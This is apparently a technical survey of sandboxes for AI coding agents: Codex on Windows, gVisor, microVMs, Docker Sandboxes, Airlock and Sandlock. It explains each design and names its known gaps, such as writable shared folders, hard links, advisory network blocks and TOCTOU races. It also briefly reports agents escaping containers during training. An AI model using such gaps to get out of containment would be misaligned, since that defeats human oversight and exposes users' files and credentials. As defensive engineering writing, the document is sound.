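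Blocked operations are easier to diagnose on macOS than on Linux. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide to Anthropic's open-source sandboxing package, notes that macOS records violations in its system log, while on Linux a developer needs a tracing tool such as `strace`. Agents also benefit from knowing why a command was blocked. In Cursor's early tests, agents repeated the same failed command without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the command output to name the restriction responsible and sometimes recommend asking for more permissions, after which agents recovered much better.

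### Why OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes what the team tried next, including the attempts that failed.

The team looked at three existing Windows mechanisms and rejected all of them.

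**AppContainer** is Windows' own sandbox for applications. The operating system enforces its boundary, but it suits programs whose exact access needs are known in advance. It is a poor fit for Codex, which runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model chooses.

**Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. Its isolation is much stronger and it runs ordinary software, but it doesn't suit Codex, which has to work on the user's actual files with the user's installed tools. Windows Home editions also don't include it.

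**Integrity labels** mark processes and files as low, medium or high trust, and Windows stops a process from writing to anything with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex at low integrity and relabelled the project folder as low, without needing administrator rights. But relabelling the folder would have let every low-integrity process on the computer write to it, so a compromised program unrelated to Codex could have altered the developer's source code.

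Browser developers had faced a narrower version of the problem. Chromium's Windows sandbox combines restricted tokens, job objects (which manage a group of processes together), separate desktops and integrity levels. OpenAI reused some of these parts to sandbox programs it had not written and could not change.

### The write-restricted token

OpenAI's first Windows prototype did not need administrator rights. Windows gives every user, group and login session a security identifier (SID), and each file has an access control list that specifies which SIDs may read, write or run it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user had made writable, but explicitly denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.

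The other feature is the write-restricted token, an access token that adds a second check to every write. The user must have permission as usual, and so must at least one SID on a separate restricted list. Codex's list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers nearly all users. The table shows four cases.

| Where the command tries to write | Does the user have access? | Does a SID on the restricted list have access? | Result |
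|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the project | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| The project's `.git` folder | Yes | No, OpenAI denied it | Refused |
| The user's Documents folder | Yes | Normally no | Refused |
| A folder outside the project that Everyone may write to | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

The last row describes a gap in the protection. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox can't fully protect folders that the Everyone group can write to. Codex may warn about these folders, and OpenAI advises removing that write permission where appropriate.

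The design requires Codex to change the access lists on the developer's real files, which can be slow in a large project. Changing the policy later may mean going through the files again, whereas on macOS Codex can just generate a different profile.

### Blocking the network

Write-restricted tokens don't restrict network access, and installing rules in Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. The prototype instead tried to make common tools fail when they connected to the network. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a proxy address where nothing was listening, gave Git a connection command that always failed, and placed dummy versions of the SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path.

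This stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it only "advisory". The variables are a convention that a program can ignore by opening a connection itself. Malicious code would do so deliberately, and some harmless programs do so because their developers wrote their own networking code. The operating system had no rule against these connections.

OpenAI decided that this was too weak and gave up the goal of avoiding administrator rights. Even with Windows Firewall available, no rule could apply only to the sandboxed commands. The firewall cannot match a SID on a token's restricted list. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover Git or Python when Codex started them. A rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for the user would block everything the developer ran. Blocking a port would affect the wrong programs and leave other ports open.

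The solution was to run the commands under separate Windows accounts. During set-up, Codex creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic from the offline user. Commands that shouldn't have network access run as the offline user, so the firewall can identify them by their account. They still have a write-restricted token, so Windows still checks their writes twice.

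Codex is supposed to let commands read whatever the developer can read, but it runs them as separate Windows users, who normally can't read the developer's profile folder. The set-up program therefore grants these sandbox users read access to that profile and to common system folders. This can take a long time, so it runs in the background. The list of folders is a best effort, so if a command still can't read a folder, the developer can add it for the session.

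### The four layers of the Codex sandbox

The change of user also complicated the launch. Codex runs as the developer and could create a restricted token for the sandbox user, but Windows did not reliably let it start a process with that token. OpenAI solved this with a small intermediate program that already runs as the sandbox user. The final design has four layers:

- **`codex.exe`** is the harness. It runs as the developer, without administrator rights.
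- **`codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`** creates the users, firewall rules and file permissions, and is the only part that needs administrator approval. It stores the sandbox users' passwords in encrypted form, in a place those users can't read.
- **`codex-command-runner.exe`** starts as the sandbox user, creates a restricted token from its own token and uses it to launch the command.
- **The child process** is the command itself, with its descendants.

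By default, Codex also gives sandboxed commands a private desktop, which separates them from the windows of the developer's other programs.

The prototype is still in use as Codex's "unelevated" sandbox mode. OpenAI recommends the newer design, which it now calls the "elevated" sandbox, but company policies may forbid new local users, firewall changes or the login rights that the sandbox users need. Codex can then switch to the weaker unelevated mode, which keeps the limits on writes but has only the environment-level network controls. OpenAI suggests that users in this position ask their IT department to allow the elevated sandbox.

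Wiesen's account comes from the product's developer and reports no independent attempt to break the finished sandbox. It is most convincing on why the rejected designs failed, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate those problems and can point to specific Windows behaviour for each.

### Other approaches on Windows

Cursor, Zed and Claude Code avoid most of this work by running their Linux sandboxes in WSL2, the Windows Subsystem for Linux. WSL2 runs a real Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine, so namespaces, Landlock and seccomp are available. Haugland's reason, similar to Wiesen's, is that most Windows sandboxing mechanisms suit browsers rather than general development tools.

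WSL2 runs Linux in a virtual machine but is less isolated than that suggests, because its Linux programs can normally read the Windows drives and start Windows programs. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the Unix socket that WSL uses to start Windows programs, so a developer who needs one has to exempt that command from the sandbox.

WSL2 is also a poor fit for some projects. Developers who build Windows software need Windows tools, and OpenAI warns that Linux programs may work more slowly on files stored in Windows folders. In Zed, users on macOS and ordinary Linux can approve network access to a single host, but under WSL they must allow all network access or none. If WSL isn't installed, Zed runs the agent's commands in a normal Windows shell with no sandbox. Codex users can choose between WSL2 and the native sandbox.

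Anthropic is also working on a native Windows sandbox. According to Grida, version 0.0.65 of its sandboxing package includes an alpha-stage Windows helper that uses a dedicated local account, a network block based on the Windows Filtering Platform (the system underneath Windows Firewall), file permissions, a restricted token and a job object. The design closely resembles OpenAI's, which suggests that a separate account is hard to avoid when a sandbox needs to block one group of commands from the network without affecting the user's other programs. Grida warns that the helper does not match the macOS and Linux versions and needs its own installation and testing. Claude Code's documentation still lists native Windows as unsupported.

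In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which may eventually make such constructions unnecessary. Developers declare which files and network resources an agent needs, and Windows enforces those limits at run time, according to SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents*. Holmwood (2026) notes in *MXC Internals* that no operating system maker had previously provided a native solution for code that agents run.

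OpenAI added MXC to Codex as an opt-in feature in September 2026, according to code-change notes in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026). The notes also report that MXC allows traffic in both directions between the sandbox and other programs on the same computer, so it cannot enforce a rule that stops the agent from running a local server. If a user sets that rule together with Codex's managed network access, Codex rejects the combination instead of silently ignoring the rule.

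### What four products restrict by default

The table compares the defaults for shell commands in the current documentation of the four products. It assumes that the sandbox is running.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from version 1.14 |
| Can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | The file system, except ignored files | Most of the file system |
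| Can write | The working folder | The workspace | The workspace and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder |
| Git data in the project | Hooks and configuration are read-only | All read-only | Hooks and configuration are read-only | All read-only |
| Network | Asks about each new domain | Off | Off, or limited to listed domains | Off until the user approves |
| Native Windows sandbox | No, needs WSL2 | Yes | No, needs WSL2 | No, needs WSL |

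Cursor's network entry is unclear because its documentation gives two different defaults. One passage describes all network access as blocked, while another describes access as allowed to domains on the user's own list and Cursor's built-in list. The built-in list is long and includes `github.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, so the difference matters to anyone who relies on the network rules to stop data from leaving. They can choose the setting that allows only their own list.

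The products also differ in how much of the `.git` folder they protect. Codex and Zed stop sandboxed commands from writing to it at all, so even a commit has to happen outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor block writes only to the hooks and configuration, which can make Git run other programs. This is more convenient, but a mistaken command can damage the project's history.

All four let a sandboxed command read most of the disk, including the developer's SSH keys unless the user adds a rule to block them. For agents on developers' machines, Wang and Zheng instead recommended blocking reads of most of the home directory by default. Wiesen's trouble with profile folders shows why companies hesitate to do this. Compilers and package managers read settings, libraries and caches from all over the disk, and many break if they can't. Claude Code users can block reads of the home folder except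 for the project, but they may have to add more exceptions for their tools.

### A separate account for the agent

Hazmat, an open-source tool, keeps the agent out of the developer's home folder by running it under a separate user account. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, this account has its own home folder, and the user shares only the project with it. When the agent tries to open the developer's SSH key, the operating system checks its permissions as it would for any other user of the computer. Codex on Windows also runs commands under separate accounts, but OpenAI created them so that the firewall could recognise the commands, and then restored read access to the developer's files.

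Hazmat also wraps the whole harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the harness's built-in file tools run under the restricted account along with the shell commands it starts. Claude Code's own sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules instead.

Before a session, Hazmat can show the user what the agent will be able to read, write and connect to. On macOS, it then backs up the project, generates a sandbox policy for that session, switches to the agent's account and starts the harness. A firewall rule is already in force by then. The separate account and the session policy overlap, so a mistake in one does not necessarily expose the developer's files.

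The project includes a demonstration in which a confined command writes a file to a test project but fails to read a private key in the user's real home folder. This is a useful check of an installation, but it tests only one way of reaching one protected file. The project also calls its design verified, based on a specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a computer can check their properties. Help Net Security points out that this check covers the containment model, not the installed program, which can have its own bugs.

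A separate account also requires more setup. The agent has no access to the developer's home folder, so it starts without their personal settings, credentials and caches, and a task that needs a private package registry must be configured first. This is easier to accept for an agent that works on one project for a long time than for one that moves between many.

### The shared dependence on the host kernel

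All of these designs rely on the host's kernel to enforce the rules, so a process that gains control of the kernel through a bug can bypass the file rules, the network rules and the separation between accounts all at once. Zed warns users that operating systems have had bugs in their security features and that its own code may have bugs too.

A seccomp filter can reduce this risk by blocking system calls the workload does not need, because a process can't exploit a bug in code it can't reach. But compilers, test runners and package managers use a wide range of calls, so a filter for a coding agent has to leave much of the kernel reachable.

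Developers sometimes try to add protection by running a process sandbox inside a container, but this can be difficult to set up. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap can't mount a fresh copy of `/proc`, the folder through which Linux exposes information about processes. Claude Code has a setting that reuses the container's existing `/proc`, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox and recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details*, an older guide to Codex, noted that Landlock and seccomp might not work in a container at all. It advised users to make the container restrictive enough and then turn off Codex's sandbox.

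Where a process sandbox does work inside a container, it narrows what each command can do. Suppose a container holds a project and a folder of deployment credentials. Landlock rules inside the container could let the test runner write to the project but keep it out of the credentials folder. A file operation then succeeds only if both the container's settings and the Landlock rules allow it. But the same host kernel enforces both and handles the test runner's system calls, so an attacker who can exploit a bug in that kernel does not have to defeat a second kernel to reach the host.

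## User-space kernels, microVMs and full virtual machines

User-space kernels and virtual machines put a second kernel between the agent and the host, so exploiting a bug in that second kernel is not enough on its own to take over the host. To see how the designs differ, suppose `cargo build` has started the Rust compiler, which asks to open `src/main.rs`.

### Opening a file in gVisor

gVisor is an open-source user-space kernel that Google also uses internally. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program from the host's point of view but does the work of a kernel for the programs inside the sandbox. According to gVisor, its developers rewrote the Linux system call interface from scratch in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. They also rewrote memory management, file systems and networking. The Sentry keeps its own list of processes, for example, so when a sandboxed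 program asks for its process number, the Sentry can reply without contacting the host kernel.

Opening a file does involve the host:

1. The compiler makes the system call. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept it and hand it to the Sentry, so the host kernel does not carry it out.
2. The Sentry works out which file the path refers to inside the sandbox.
3. The Sentry makes its own open request to the host kernel. It has to start from a folder handle supplied by the Gofer, a helper process outside the sandbox, and it can't follow symbolic links (files that point to other files).
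4. The host kernel opens the file for the Sentry, which then replies to the compiler.

In gVisor's original design, the Gofer opened files because Google's internal services used remote file systems and Google did not want to trust the Sentry with the credentials. The public version mostly handles local files, so sending the Gofer a message for every operation added delay with little benefit (gVisor, 2023). The newer mode, directfs, made one file-status call more than twice as fast and cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12%. However, it requires the Sentry's seccomp filter to allow file system calls that were previously blocked, so gVisor now depends more on Linux's own file isolation.

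gVisor's *Filesystem* confirms that directfs is on by default and that operators can turn it off for more security at lower speed. The default affects one of the project's main security claims. gVisor's *Security Model* lists as a principle that the Sentry may not open new files, but an earlier passage on the same page makes an exception for directfs.

An attacker who controls the compiler has to attack the Sentry first. A successful attack gives access to the sandbox's files and a restricted set of host system calls. To go further, the attacker needs a second bug, in the host kernel. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. But the Sentry is a large program that processes hostile input, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites earlier research that documented vulnerabilities in the Sentry's network code. The Sentry is also an incomplete rewrite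 of Linux, so a tool that needs a missing kernel feature won't work.

### Opening the same file in a virtual machine

In a microVM, a real Linux kernel inside the guest handles the compiler's request. If `src/main.rs` is on the guest's virtual disk, the guest kernel looks up the path itself. If the data isn't already in memory, the guest kernel requests the relevant blocks from the virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that runs the guest and emulates its devices, reads those blocks from a disk image, which is an ordinary file on the host. The host kernel receives a request to read part of that image, but not the name of the file the compiler requested.

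An attacker who controls the guest kernel has to find a bug in the VMM's emulated devices or in the hypervisor to reach the host. Firecracker, Amazon's VMM, emulates few devices. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of Amazon's research paper, puts the VMM at about 50,000 lines of Rust and notes that it leaves jobs such as scheduling and memory management to Linux. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* lists nearly all its virtual devices: a network card, a disk, a channel to the host, a source of random numbers, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. According to LWN, the keyboard has a single key, which the guest uses to request a reset. Firecracker also loads the Linux kernel directly instead of emulating a BIOS, which helped it start in under 125 milliseconds when AWS launched it. A seccomp filter and a helper program called the jailer restrict the Firecracker process, so an attacker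 who takes over an emulated device still has limited access to the host.

That list has no device for sharing a folder, but a coding agent usually works on the developer's own project folder. Other virtual machines share folders through virtio-fs. The guest kernel turns the compiler's request to open a file into a message, and a file server outside the guest opens the real file. This server handles paths that a hostile guest may have chosen, so it is part of the trusted computing base. If it followed a symbolic link out of the project, the guest could read other files on the host without exploiting a kernel bug.

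A full virtual machine handles the request the same way but usually has more code underneath. QEMU, a widely used VMM, can also emulate USB, video and audio devices, and each device gives the guest more code to attack. The categories of microVM and full virtual machine overlap. Prasakis's SideKernel and Anthropic's Cowork both use Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS, but Prasakis calls his design a microVM because it runs a stripped-down Linux kernel, while Anthropic calls Cowork's a full virtual machine.

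| Backend | Kernel that handles the request | What the host kernel receives | What the attacker faces after taking over that kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | The host's | The original request | Nothing, the host has already fallen |
| gVisor | The Sentry | A restricted open request from the Sentry | The Sentry's own restrictions and the host kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | Linux in the guest | At most a read of the disk image | A few emulated devices, the hypervisor and the limits on the Firecracker process |
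| Full virtual machine | The guest's | At most a read of the disk image, unless the folder is shared | More emulated devices and the hypervisor |

gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they also warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure. Device emulation can be more complex than a simple system call, and the host programs that support a virtual machine often run without a sandbox of their own. The developers have an interest in this comparison, since they offer the alternative, but the point about host programs is easy to check for any particular product. They also acknowledge that gVisor provides little protection against side channels, which leak data through shared hardware such as the processor.

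### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that runs in browsers and on servers. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can call only the functions that the host program provides, so if none of them opens files, it can't open `src/main.rs`. To get around this limit, an attacker has to find a bug in the runtime, which executes the WebAssembly code, or in one of the functions the host provides.

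Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes a product of this kind, now in technical preview. The agent runs in a WebAssembly sandbox, and the JavaScript or Python it writes runs in a more restricted runtime nested inside. The product blocks outbound connections by default and removes runtime functions that could have unintended effects. Akamai says this avoids the overhead of starting a microVM, though its page is promotional and gives no measurements. The design suits short calculations and scripts, and each step in the preview finishes in about a minute. It is poorly suited to `cargo build`, because compilers and package managers are designed for a complete operating system.

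### gVisor and a local virtual machine at Anthropic

Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container with a temporary file system for each session, and can't access the user's computer. The sandbox therefore mainly has to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from each other. Before launch, Anthropic focused its security review on the newer components it had built around gVisor, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

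Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, needs access to the user's files. Anthropic decided that Cowork's users should not have to approve shell commands, which they often can't read, so the boundary had to be absolute and always on. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and HCS, Microsoft's equivalent, on Windows. The virtual machine could access only the user's selected folder and the `.claude` folder on the host's disk. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

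The agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and carries out its actions, also ran inside this machine. No program outside the machine was allowed to exempt a command from the boundary. Claude Code's harness, by contrast, runs outside the sandbox and can exempt commands, for example after a careless approval.

With this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, including the agent that might have helped fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now keep responding if the virtual machine crashes and help the user investigate.

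Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network controls on any code the agent runs. But because the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, a bug in how it processes files or model output could affect the host directly. The guarantee that no outside program can grant an exception now depends on how Anthropic writes the loop.

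Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs on the user's computer that offer tools or data to the agent, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break their dependencies. Some also had to run on the host to communicate with other local programs, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine does not restrict them, so a malicious server could do whatever its host account permits.

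Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork, two of which operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained root access in the guest. Users can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. Administrators can limit which folders users may share. Cowork has to resolve symbolic links before it checks whether a path is allowed, because a link inside a permitted folder could otherwise lead outside it.

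Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor have been dependable across its products. However, a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed, letting files leave Cowork through an approved domain.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in its own microVM and gives it nearly complete freedom inside. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent has an ordinary user account but can run commands as administrator. Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on user accounts inside the guest. The agent can install packages and change the system without asking the developer, and these changes last until the developer deletes the sandbox.

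Many software projects also need Docker, for example to start a test database. Access to the host's Docker socket would let the agent escape the virtual machine, just as it would defeat a process sandbox. Docker therefore runs a separate copy of Docker Engine, the background program that builds and runs containers, inside each microVM. When the agent runs `docker build`, that engine handles the command, and any containers it creates stay inside the microVM. The agent has no connection to the developer's own containers or the engine that manages them.

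Local MCP servers are an exception, as in Cowork. They run on the host, and the agent calls them through a gateway. Any container they start uses the host's Docker Engine. Docker tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted host software.

Developers can choose how much of the project to share:

- **A direct mount** gives the agent write access to the real project folder. Hard links can extend this access further. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if a file in the project is also linked from somewhere else on the disk, the agent's edits change it there too. Docker's file rules check only the path inside the project and do not catch this.
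- **Clone mode** gives the guest a read-only view of the repository and a private copy to work on. The developer fetches the agent's changes through Git and decides whether to merge them. The agent can't alter the original, but it can read everything in the folder, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file with passwords.
- **A mountless sandbox** receives no project folder from the host.

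The sandbox also has smaller connections to the host. Programs in it can write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting anything on the host. Supported agents also share a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A sandbox with write access to this folder can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows. Docker's documentation describes the folder as read-only by default in one passage and read-write by default in another, so users should check or set the mode themselves.

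### Sandboxes on Kubernetes

Organisations that run agents on servers often use Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines in pods, groups of one or more containers that run together. Pods normally share the host's kernel, but the RuntimeClass setting can select a different runtime for a pod. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes two mature options. gVisor puts the Sentry between the pod and the host kernel, while Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

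Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, builds on this setting. It lets an operator request an isolated workspace with a stable identity, intended partly for running model-written code. Extensions can keep a pool of workspaces already running, so that a new session doesn't have to wait for one to start. Podala Narasimha's example selects gVisor and also restricts the pod, which gets no Kubernetes credentials, runs without administrator rights, and has a read-only system disk and fixed limits on memory and processor time. On a cluster that supports Kata, an operator can switch to it by changing the runtime's name.

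The big cloud providers offer different levels of support, according to the same paper:

| Service | Isolated runtime | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Kubernetes Engine | gVisor, with a managed version of Agent Sandbox | Google |
| Azure Kubernetes Service | Kata Containers, on machines that run Azure Linux | Microsoft |
| Amazon EKS | gVisor or Kata Containers, if the customer installs it | The customer |

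Customers on Amazon's service therefore have to install security updates for the runtime themselves. Podala Narasimha also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox shared by several users can carry data or injected instructions from one user to the next. The paper is a design proposal by a single researcher and reports no measurements of speed or attack success.

### SideKernel and how many developers use a sandbox

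Prasakis built SideKernel to make a microVM convenient enough for everyday work with Claude Code on a Mac. Its VMM, which he wrote in Swift, starts a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project with an Ubuntu file system. It shares the developer's current folder with the guest through virtio-fs. Each session gets a new virtual machine, but a `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions.

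Prasakis deliberately accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the current folder, as it could without a sandbox, though access to a file outside that folder requires the user's approval on the host. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could expose a harmful service there. SideKernel can't test native Mac applications because the guest runs Linux.

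The evaluation used 23 yes-or-no tests of whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do something, such as copy an image into the agent's session. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM sandboxes, SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru, each passed 12. SideKernel passed more of the nine file-sharing tests than Docker Sandboxes (8 to 6) but fewer of the five networking tests (3 to 5), partly because SideKernel users can't write their own list of permitted domains.

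These scores don't measure speed, ease of use or resistance to attack. Prasakis based the tests on the same user complaints that guided SideKernel's design and ran them himself, which he acknowledges is a source of bias. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

The complaints came from a survey that also asked about sandbox use. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents:

| Use of an isolation environment for coding agents | Respondents | Share |
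|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

The last two rows add up to 42 people, but seven of those who had never used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. That leaves 35 of the 68, or about half, who did not report using a sandbox. This number may be slightly too high, because Codex and Cursor turn on a process sandbox by default and some users may not have counted it. However, 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

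Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks sandbox use among all developers is probably much lower than 38.2%. The sample is too small and informal to give a reliable overall figure, but it is useful evidence that many technically skilled people run agents without a separate sandbox.

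The reasons had more to do with awareness and effort than with speed. Respondents could give several reasons, and 21 of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered using one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set up their tools again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files, while only four said the sandbox was slow.

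### Airlock and a compromised host

In most of these designs, the host holds the rules, credentials and logs, so an agent that escapes to the host may be able to change or steal them. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to protect all three even if the host's operating system and hypervisor are working with the agent. They cite reports of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines, including several during training at OpenAI.

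Airlock uses confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware prevent the hypervisor from reading or altering these machines' memory. The agent runs in one, and the supervisor, the trusted process that decides what the agent may do, runs in a second, called the Airlock VM. The agent's machine has no disk or network card of its own and reaches storage and the network only through the Airlock VM.

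When the compiler in the agent's machine opens `src/main.rs`, the guest kernel places a request in memory shared only with the Airlock VM. The Airlock VM checks the request against the file policy and then opens the file on a disk it controls. Network connections follow a similar route. The design adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell, which already had a separate supervisor. If the agent takes over its guest kernel, it can send false requests, but the Airlock VM still checks each one and the agent can't change the policy.

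The trusted computing base no longer includes the host, but it does include the processor, its modified firmware and the whole Airlock VM, including the VM's own Linux kernel. A bug in the code that handles the agent's requests could therefore still defeat the policy. Airlock does not prevent misuse of services that the policy permits. Its guarantees also don't cover other files on the host, which an agent that escaped to the host might reach.

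Abdollahi and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw on 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for agents. Four tasks relied mainly on the disk, four on memory and computation, and four on the network. OpenClaw completed six runs of each task in each setup, using GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's online service. For comparison, the researchers ran unmodified OpenShell with its supervisor and agent in a single confidential virtual machine.

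| Mean time per task | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System time (local commands, files and the harness) | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| End-to-end | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

System time rose by a third, but the user would notice a much smaller difference because the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. The agent's steps also varied between runs. For example, disk tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. System time per step, a fairer measure of local overhead, rose by 28%.

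The comparison measures the overhead of adding the second machine, not the full overhead of moving an agent from an ordinary laptop into Airlock. No commercial processor supported Arm's confidential computing features yet, so the researchers emulated them on a small development board. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Airlock can also keep an audit ledger of the agent's file operations and network connections. It copies the records to an external service that never alters or deletes entries, so an attacker who later takes over the Airlock VM can't rewrite them. Turning the ledger on raised the mean task time by a further 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, nearly all because each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second for the external service to store its record. File operations don't wait, so an attacker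 who took over the VM could still erase the last few seconds of file records.

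## How a policy becomes enforced rules, and what it says about files

Software enforces a written policy by turning it into checks on what the agent does. The kernel can make some of these checks alone. A rule such as "write only in the project folder" has the same result whenever it is checked, so a sandbox can give it to the kernel before the agent's command starts. Other rules depend on information that exists only while the command runs, such as "cut off the network once the tests start", because the model chooses when to start the tests. For these rules, the kernel has to pause the command and get a decision from a supervisor outside the sandbox.

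Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock around this split. Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point that can decide it reliably. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

| Rule | When the answer is known | What enforces it in Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/usr`, write only in the project | Before the command starts | Landlock |
| Connect only to TCP port 443 | Before the command starts | Landlock |
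| Never make a particular system call | Before the command starts | Seccomp filter |
| Connect only to a named host | When the program connects | Supervisor |
| Cut off the network when the tests start | When a process starts the test runner | Supervisor |
| Hold back file changes until the command ends | At each write | Supervisor |

### From kernel rules to a supervisor

Sandlock creates a child process for the agent's command. The child applies Landlock and then a seccomp filter, and waits for the parent to signal that the supervisor is ready. It then starts the command, so no untrusted code runs before the supervisor is listening.

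Landlock enforces the rules on files and TCP ports. It also stops sandboxed processes from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to their abstract Unix sockets, which have no file on disk. These two protections need Linux 6.12, and by default Sandlock won't run on anything older. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), which developers use to build Sandlock into other programs, lets them skip or disable individual protections on older kernels. A harness built with it can run with weaker protection than its users expect.

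The seccomp filter blocks some system calls, allows most, and sends the rest to the supervisor, including those that start programs, open connections, create processes or request memory. The supervisor counts processes and memory to enforce limits on both. Wang and Zheng consider these limits good enough for buggy code but recommend cgroups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

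The filter passes calls to the supervisor through seccomp user notification. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, a single call goes through these steps:

1. A thread makes a system call that the filter has marked for the supervisor. The kernel pauses the thread and does not carry out the call.
2. The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments, the thread's ID and a unique ID for this notification.
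3. If an argument is a memory address, the supervisor can read what is stored there, which a seccomp filter cannot do.
4. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid. The thread may have ended, and Linux may have given its ID to an unrelated thread.
5. The supervisor replies. It can supply a result itself, either success or an error, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

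### The gap between checking and using

Telling the kernel to continue can be unsafe because threads in one program share memory. Suppose thread A requests a connection to a package registry while thread B in the same program is running malicious code.

| Step | What happens | Address in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A asks to connect, and the kernel pauses it | Package registry |
| 2 | The supervisor reads the address and finds it on the allowlist | Package registry |
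| 3 | Thread B, which is still running, overwrites the address | Unknown server |
| 4 | The supervisor replies "continue", and the kernel reads the address again and connects | Unknown server |

The kernel used a different address from the one the supervisor had approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. The Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* explains that ordinary seccomp filters avoid it because they can't follow memory addresses, so they never check a value that another thread could replace.

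Sandlock's supervisor avoids the race by making the connection itself instead of letting the original call continue. It copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to connect through a duplicate of the program's socket. Thread B can still change the address in shared memory, but nothing reads it from there again.

This doesn't work when the agent starts a program, because `execve` replaces the process that calls it, and the supervisor can't do that on the process's behalf. Instead, Sandlock freezes every other thread and process that could change the same memory, reads the command and then lets the call continue. If the system doesn't allow Sandlock to freeze them, Sandlock refuses the call. Sandlock leaves access control for file paths to Landlock, which checks the file that the kernel actually opens.

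The Linux man-pages warn that user notification can't be used to implement a security policy. This warning applies to a supervisor that approves calls and lets the kernel continue them. Sandlock avoids this for connections, and Landlock still applies underneath. The man-pages also warn that a process may bypass the supervisor if it can install another seccomp filter. OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent runtime, blocks the agent from installing one.

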